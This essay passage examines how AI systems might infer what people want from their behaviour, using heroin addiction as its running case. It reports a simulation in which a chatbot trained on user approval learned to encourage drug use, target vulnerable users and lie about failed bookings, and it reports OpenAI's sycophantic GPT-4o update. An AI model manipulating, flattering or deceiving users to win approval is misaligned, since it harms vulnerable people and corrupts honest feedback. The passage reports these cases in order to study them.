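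For political tweets, the obvious explanation is that anger captures attention even when people would rather not give it, but participants may also enjoy a political fight and have been reluctant to admit it, even in a survey. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not measure whether reading the tweets left anyone better off.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on people's answers. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. If these answers express people's considered wishes, some people want, on reflection, to see their opponents insulted.

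The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only one point in time. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. An algorithm that learns from users for years helps shape the choices that researchers later treat as the users' own.

### Chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users

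Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written, a chatbot can write a reply to suit one person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to test what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, so nobody with a real addiction took part.

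The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it to write more replies like those with the highest ratings and fewer like those with the lowest. In one setting, the users consulted the chatbot as a therapist about problems such as drinking, gambling, smoking or drug use. One simulated user had smoked for over 25 years, had failed several times to quit and had just learned that he had high blood pressure. He asked whether it was too late to stop.

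The researchers designed vulnerable users like this man to approve of replies that supported the harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging such users to take drugs, steal or become violent, and sometimes explaining how. Its training gave it no incentive to consider whether a user who wanted to relapse also wanted to recover, because each reply received its rating before the consequences came.

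Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Invented ratings show why such a small group is enough to affect what the chatbot learns. Suppose ordinary users rate sensible advice at 0.8, while vulnerable users rate it at 0.3 and encouragement at 0.9. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.79, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 0.802. The gain is small, but no user's rating falls to offset it.

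Another setting resembles the forced heroin model, except that the chatbot persuades users instead of forcing them. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but they suggest that a chatbot could learn which users are most likely to have a good experience in the short term and encourage only them.

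The usual remedies worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful advice to vulnerable users, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, though, the chatbot began to talk users out of booking once lying about failed bookings no longer worked.

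The simulation shows what this kind of training does if some people approve of what harms them. It cannot show how many real people do, because the researchers chose how many of the simulated users would. They also decided which replies counted as harmful. A company with only the ratings would just see that its chatbot had become slightly more popular.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

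During training, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well.

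This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The account is still useful because OpenAI had little reason to invent it. OpenAI could observe people's approval directly, and within days it concluded that it had misread what the approval meant.

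OpenAI reached this conclusion by comparing the model's behaviour with the company's published principles, which discourage flattery, and putting those principles ahead of the ratings. It did not measure users' welfare. Most people would probably agree with the decision, but some users had liked the flattering version, and a defender of revealed preference could say that OpenAI took away something those users wanted.

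In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when a reply pleases someone today and embarrasses them next week, but it would help less when months of flattery have taught someone to want more of it, since that person might report being satisfied throughout.

### A verdict on compulsive use

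In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reports that the jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, and failed to warn users.

The woman started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). She said constant notifications made it almost impossible to stop, and she blamed features such as autoplay and recommendation algorithms for her depression and suicidal thoughts. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, autoplay raises p by making system 2 less likely to regain control between videos.

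Her lawyers also showed the jury an internal Meta document reportedly showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. The children could have returned more often because they enjoyed Instagram more or because they found it harder to resist, so the figure is ambiguous evidence of what they wanted.

The jury could go beyond such figures because it heard about the woman's life as well as her use. But the defence explained her problems differently. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the companies questioned whether social media addiction is scientifically valid and suggested that alleged abuse by her parents had caused her problems. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated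 Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed.

Even if the verdict stands, it does not show what the woman wanted, because the jury only had to decide about negligence and harm. This matters less for a child, whose wishes adults often overrule, than it would for an adult heroin user, who might accept the harm for the sake of the drug. Proof of the harm would not show that the adult was mistaken.

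### Comparing use with life without it

Researchers can measure welfare independently of use by taking the product away. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who agreed to stop using social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier. This is better evidence than any log of visits because it includes how people fare without the product. This method requires assuming that people want to be happy, but unlike the phone-use experiment, it does not require an assumption about which of a person's choices to trust.

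This method would be misleading for heroin, because the drug changes what life without it is like. Kleinberg and colleagues leave such changes out of their model, but a small extension can include them. In the feed with p at 0.9, system 2 enjoys five items worth 3 each, for a total of 15. The visit takes as long as 14 items, and that time would be worth 14 elsewhere, so the user gains 1. Now suppose that the product causes withdrawal, so that the same time away from it is worth −14. The visit is still worth 15, but the gain now appears to be 29.

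A researcher who took heroin away from a daily user for three days and recorded the user's distress would make the same error and conclude that the drug was doing the user a lot of good. To detect the harm, the researcher would need to compare the user with a similar person who had never started, or with the same person long after stopping, but records of the user's present use contain neither comparison.

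## Assumptions about rationality that break the tie

An observer can use Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses about a daily heroin user. Under the first, the user is rational and wants heroin. Under the second, the user is biased and buys heroin without wanting it. Both hypotheses assign a probability of 1 to the user buying heroin every day, so the odds between them stay the same no matter how many purchases the observer sees.

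Now suppose the user can pay to block their own access to heroin for a month. A rational user who wants heroin has little reason to do this, so the observer gives it a probability of 0.02 under H1. A biased user who foresees their own craving might do it, so the observer gives it 0.3 under H2. If the user pays, the odds become 0.3/0.02, or 15 to 1 in favour of H2. If the user does not pay, the odds move only to 1.4 to 1 in favour of H1.

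But a rational user who wants heroin might block access for another reason, such as an approaching drug test at work (H3). Suppose the observer still gives a 50% chance that the user wants heroin, but splits it equally between H1 and H3. If a user under H3 has a 0.58 chance of paying, the average for users who want heroin is (0.02 + 0.58)/2 = 0.3. This is the same as for H2, so the payment leaves the odds even. If the observer had instead given H1 49% and H3 only 1%, the payment would make the odds about 10 to 1 in favour of H2.

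The observer could check whether the user has a drug test coming up. If not, the user may be taking a break to lower their tolerance, so that later doses feel stronger. The observer can investigate this too, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some account in which the user wants heroin will fit whatever the user does. The probabilities of 0.02 and 0.3 also came from the observer's beliefs about how rational and biased people behave, so the payment is evidence only for someone who already holds such beliefs.

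### What a normative assumption does

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. An observer can add it to the prior or apply it as an extra update later. For example, if the observer gives one of the pairs four times as much weight as the other, the odds stay at 4 to 1 whatever the observer sees, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

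Armstrong infers that these assumptions are part of the definition of what a person wants, not a way of discovering it. A reader objected that this assumes there is no independent fact to discover. If there is one, a normative assumption could be true or false, although we couldn't tell which from behaviour.

A user might buy heroin every day, have once paid to block their own access, and say when calm that they want to stop. Different assumptions about rationality lead to different conclusions about what this person wants.

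| Assumption | Conclusion about this user |
|---|---|
| People are nearly rational | They want heroin and had some other reason to block access |
| Biases come from a known list | They may not want heroin, if the list includes craving or present bias |
| People share biases, or have the same biases in different tasks | It depends on how other people choose, or how this user chooses in other matters |
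| Preferences do not depend on what the AI does | An injection would not make them want heroin, but their existing habit remains ambiguous |
| Reflective judgements outrank impulsive ones | They want to stop |
| People's shared judgements of one another are roughly right | They want to stop, if that is what most people would say |

### Near-rationality and lists of biases

A gambler may bet on red after every run of black because he thinks red is due. An observer who assumes that people are nearly rational would conclude that he likes betting on red after black, when he only wants to win money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the broader claim that human behaviour approximately maximises a utility function.

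Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more sophisticated version, in which people make good use of limited time and attention, and their biases would have been efficient in an ancestral environment. A strong pull towards anything that relieves pain may have served people well before heroin was available. The observer could then explain craving as a useful response in the wrong environment. But Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely difficult in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which would make using contraception a mistake.

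Alternatively, an observer could allow only biases that psychologists have documented. This prevents the observer from inventing a new bias whenever they dislike someone's choice, but someone has to compile the list. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* excludes stereotyping from one of its sets of test questions because it classifies stereotyping as a social bias rather than a cognitive one. Someone must make a similar decision about whether craving belongs on the list, and that decision largely determines what the observer will conclude about a heroin user.

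Some entries are also hard to distinguish from preferences. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Suppose someone will pay $10 more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number, and $10 more for the same bottle if they can drink it by the sea. Most people would call only the first effect a bias. Badger and colleagues' patients put a higher price on a dose when craving, which could likewise reflect a bias or a taste.

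### Learning a bias from other people or other tasks

An observer could measure how someone chooses in situations where their aims are clear, and assume that they choose in the same way when buying heroin. Suppose a user gives delayed rewards half weight in choices about money. If a dose causes a later harm of 10, buying it implies that they enjoy it by at least 5. But if they give the future only a quarter of its weight when heroin is involved, buying implies only that they enjoy it by at least 2.5. Giordano and colleagues' patients did discount heroin more steeply than money, so the assumption could lead the observer to overestimate how much a user must enjoy the drug.

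Some biases may carry over better. The researchers who varied β for each human judgement trained a language model on a small set of questions about eight biases, then tested it on anchoring questions from another set. It answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the same model without this training. This suggests that the anchoring questions in the two sets have something in common, but the judgements used in training were artificial, and the questions had known correct answers.

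Using other people as a guide can also be misleading. Former heroin users are not a fair sample of all users, because people who really want heroin are less likely to give it up. So even if most former users say that their use was a mistake, current users may not be making the same mistake. An observer can't avoid the problem by studying everyone, either. Armstrong points out that the impossibility result still applies when an algorithm knows every human's policy.

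### Preferences that do not depend on the AI

The AI in the *Heroin model* forced heroin on a person because it attributed to them a utility function that favoured heroin only if the AI had injected it. If designers forbid utility functions that depend on what the AI does to the person, the AI must infer that someone who avoids heroin when they haven't been injected would rather not be injected.

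However, the same rule excludes harmless preferences. A person may want a second blanket if the AI has turned down the heating, or less heroin if the AI has found them a place in a methadone programme. Designers could instead let preferences depend on the person's condition but not on the AI's actions. The AI could then respond to cold or hunger, but it could also treat withdrawal as just another condition, even if it had caused the withdrawal.

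Armstrong and colleagues are more permissive and allow such conditions as long as learning is uninfluenceable, which means the AI can only discover an answer that is already settled. The designers must therefore specify how likely each reward function is to be correct in each possible world.

Suppose an AI asks a heroin user what they want and accepts the answer. The user would say "stop" when calm and "use" when craving. Each answer is right only if it is the correct reward function, and they can't both be certain to be correct in the same world, so the process is influenceable. The theory doesn't specify which answer counts or how to combine them, so the designers have to decide in advance.

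### Regret and reflection

Many people would settle the question by giving more weight to the calm answer. Armstrong examines one form of this assumption, that expressions of regret show what people want. He imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and who says they are happy when they get the sword or unhappy when they get the iPhone. This does not prove that they prefer the sword, because they may have other reasons for saying these things. But if we assume that regret is informative, we can conclude that they prefer the sword.

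The person could still want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what they want that they tell the truth by accident. Armstrong therefore lets the person influence which gift they receive. If they try to get the sword and are then pleased with it, they are probably rational. If they try to avoid it and then say that they wanted it, they are probably irrational in how they pursue gifts. A heroin user who buys a dose and then regrets it is like the person who avoids the sword and then says that they wanted it.

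A related post, also called *Normative assumptions*, distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about a decision. Someone who regrets a dose because it was contaminated may have chosen well and been unlucky, but someone who says they knew at the time that it was the wrong decision is describing themselves as partly irrational.

Regret is not always reliable evidence of what people want. People may hide their disappointment with a gift from a formal relative, and one reader suggested that some people might regret every choice they make. An AI that treated regret as the only evidence might also try to prevent regret instead of helping people get what they want. It might, for example, encourage a heroin user never to think about the past. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, but this requires the further assumption that their answers are correct.

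People can also overlook something important when they judge calmly. Someone with chronic pain may decide on a good day to give up painkillers, then ask for them when the pain returns. The request is more impulsive than the decision, but the person is now taking the pain into account. Some people use heroin partly to relieve pain, so an observer who always prefers their calm judgement could ignore one of their best reasons for using it.

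### What most people would say

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Most would probably say that someone who buys heroin every day, tries to block their own access and pleads for help does not want the life they have. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that their theorem applies to people as well as machines. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and an AI could use those assumptions too.

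But people can agree and still be wrong. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright described enslaved people's desire to escape as a disease, which he called drapetomania. An AI that learned from people who agreed with him would have treated an attempt to escape as a symptom and tried to prevent it. An AI could make a similar mistake by treating people's contempt for heroin users as insight into what those users want.

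Shared judgement is a better guide when the people being judged agree with it. Few people who fall for a trick question defend their answer once they understand it. Heroin users are more divided about their own use, so an AI would have to decide whose judgement to learn from.

### Why the model of error matters most

Christiano explains why better data and more powerful computers do not remove the need for such decisions. He describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thinks even this problem remains wide open.

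Accuracy is the usual standard for a model, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate them. For a heroin user, it would predict when they buy heroin and from whom. To do better than the user, the AI must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". An AI that counts no purchase as a mistake will try to find cheaper heroin, while one that counts every purchase made during a craving as a mistake will try to prevent those purchases.

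Christiano accepts that a simple model of error is good enough in a narrow domain where people are approximately rational, such as driving. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, because the consequences reach far beyond a simple domain. Although buying heroin looks like a narrow task, it affects a person's health, family, work and freedom, so a model that explains how someone finds a dealer may not be enough to determine whether they should go to one.

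He also thinks describing human errors is unlikely to be easier than describing all human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined. He may be too pessimistic about some mistakes. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of error to warn someone that a dose is contaminated, because the warning helps both a user who wants heroin and one who would rather stop.

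### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem before AI researchers did. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could learn to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together. If the speaker always says the same word when it rains, the word may mean "rain", or it may mean "sunshine" and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which is to assume the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent.

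David Lewis extended the problem to desires in a 1974 paper, also called *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, his version of charity, is that we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. Lewis accepted that this relies on our opinion of what someone in Karl's place ought to want, but he saw no sense in using one we don't hold instead.

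These two principles can conflict for a heroin user. If the user wants heroin, they have a good reason to buy it, but charity may lead us to attribute to them a stronger desire for health or a stable family life, which would make buying it a mistake. Someone who thinks heroin is a reasonable response to a painful life could apply charity and reach the opposite conclusion.

Charity is more useful for ruling out bizarre explanations. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis noted that if one set of beliefs and desires fits a person's behaviour, we can scramble it into a perverse set that fits equally well. He concluded that an interpretation must do more than fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs also fit the behaviour, but charity rules them out because it is unreasonable to suppose that someone wants everything to go badly and lives an ordinary life only because they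 fail to get what they want. Charity doesn't rule out either a rational user who wants heroin or a biased user who doesn't, because both are recognisably human.

### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong has tried to build normative assumptions into a method for learning preferences. He starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their own minds between situations that differ in only one way, such as "I would rather be rich than poor". An observer who could identify these comparisons would have evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that counting them as preferences is itself a normative assumption.

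An AI would discover a person's preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It would weight each preference by its strength, adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, and combine everything into a utility function.

Suppose a heroin user gives a weight of 6 to relief from heroin and 5 to being a reliable parent, and also wishes they cared less about heroin. If this wish halves the weight on relief, being a parent outweighs it by 5 to 3. If the wish reduces the weight by only a tenth, relief outweighs being a parent by 5.4 to 5. Armstrong hopes that choices like how much a wish should change a weight will not matter much to the final result. That may be true when a person's preferences mostly agree, but addiction often involves a close conflict between them.

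In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how many assumptions an AI would need. On the optimistic view, programmers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the AI generalises from them. Once it has a basic idea of what a preference is, it can learn more from psychology papers and novels. Without that idea, it might learn to predict what an author would write about craving but not treat the text as evidence about craving.

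On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few labels to separate them. The moral preference for purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The AI would then make large errors on cases unlike its examples. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories would be poorly defined. Copying the human ability to understand other people might not help either, since that ability may be just as hard to separate from the rest of the brain.

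Language models provide some support for the optimistic view. In the experiments on 29 biases, a small model given a few labelled examples identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, and it did significantly better than chance on 24 of the biases. But these were textbook biases, which people have written about at length and mostly agree on. The pessimistic view concerns cases like craving, where people disagree about the label.

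Armstrong later worked on the more general problem of extending a concept to new situations. AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, includes the example of how the concept of mass should change after someone learns special relativity. An AI that learned the concept of bias from anchoring would similarly need to determine whether and how that concept extends to craving.

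### Acting without an answer

An AI may have to act before anyone settles what the user wants. It can keep several hypotheses and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. The values below are illustrative.

| Action | Value if the user wants heroin | Value if the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supply heroin | 10 | −10 |
| Block access | −10 | 10 |
| Provide clean needles and offer treatment | 3 | 3 |

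Clean needles and an offer of treatment have the highest expected value as long as the probability that the user does not want heroin is between 35% and 65%. At 70%, blocking access has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it becomes the better choice. But this depends on how the AI scales the values for a user who wants heroin against those for a user who does not. If every value for a user who wants heroin were twice as large, the expected value would be 1 for blocking and 3.9 for the needles. The user's behaviour does not determine the relative scale, so keeping several hypotheses reduces the need for normative assumptions but does not remove it.

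The AI could also ask the user. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user does not want heroin, and the AI provides needles and treatment for the first tenth of the period while it asks questions. If the answers reveal what the user wants, the AI can do the right thing for the remaining nine-tenths, for a total of 0.3 + 9 = 9.3. If the user would give the same answers under both hypotheses, the AI learns nothing and gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9, slightly less than if it had blocked access at once. Asking helps only if the AI knows something about how the answers relate to what the user wants.

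In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone's preferences stay the same but their actions and approval differ, the difference must come from bias. A heroin user who buys a dose and disapproves of the purchase would then be biased in what they do, what they approve of, or both. The comparison does not show whether craving distorted the purchase or shame distorted the disapproval, and Martin accepted that programmers would still need to label some biases.

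Avoiding irreversible actions is a sensible precaution, because an AI can correct a temporary mistake when it learns more. But fully reversible actions may be hard to find. A drug user may die of an overdose if the AI leaves them alone. Blocking their access for a month will lower their tolerance, so their usual dose may kill them when they return to it. To keep the user's options open, the AI would have to reduce these dangers as well as avoid permanent restrictions.

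One reader of Christiano's essay proposed that an AI should protect a person's agency when their preferences are unclear. Protecting agency supports measures such as clean needles and voluntary treatment, which allow the user to continue or stop. The proposal does not settle whether to block access to heroin, because some people think blocking access reduces the user's agency and others think heroin has already reduced it.

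### Paternalism and serving the addiction

If an AI wrongly decides that a user does not want heroin, it may take away something they value and dismiss their objections as symptoms of addiction. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and other researchers, argues that a robot could serve people better by not blindly obeying them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the same reasoning would lead a robot to take control away from an irrational person. The robot would give the person's refusal less weight as it attributed more biases to them.

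The opposite mistake is to treat every purchase as a considered choice. An AI that does this might find cheaper dealers, send reminders and help the user get around obstacles they had put in their own way. If the user would rather stop, the AI is helping them act on a craving against that wish, even though doing what they ask looks respectful.

Reducing the risk of supplying heroin to people who would rather not use it can increase the risk of blocking people who want it, and vice versa. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users would rather not use heroin and 300 want it. An AI that blocks access for everyone wrongs the 300, and one that supplies everyone wrongs the 700. The AI could instead block access only for those who pay for a block. Using the probabilities for H1 and H2, that would be 210 of the 700 and 6 of the 300. Everyone it restricted would have explicitly asked for the restriction, but 490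 people who would rather not use heroin would still have access. The AI could offer them treatment without imposing it.

A user may ask the AI in the morning to block their access to heroin, then demand heroin that evening. The AI could impose a two-day delay on cancelling the block, so that the user could not remove it during a brief craving but could if they still wanted to use after two days. This rule still assumes that lasting wishes deserve more weight than brief ones, but the user could agree to it before the craving began.
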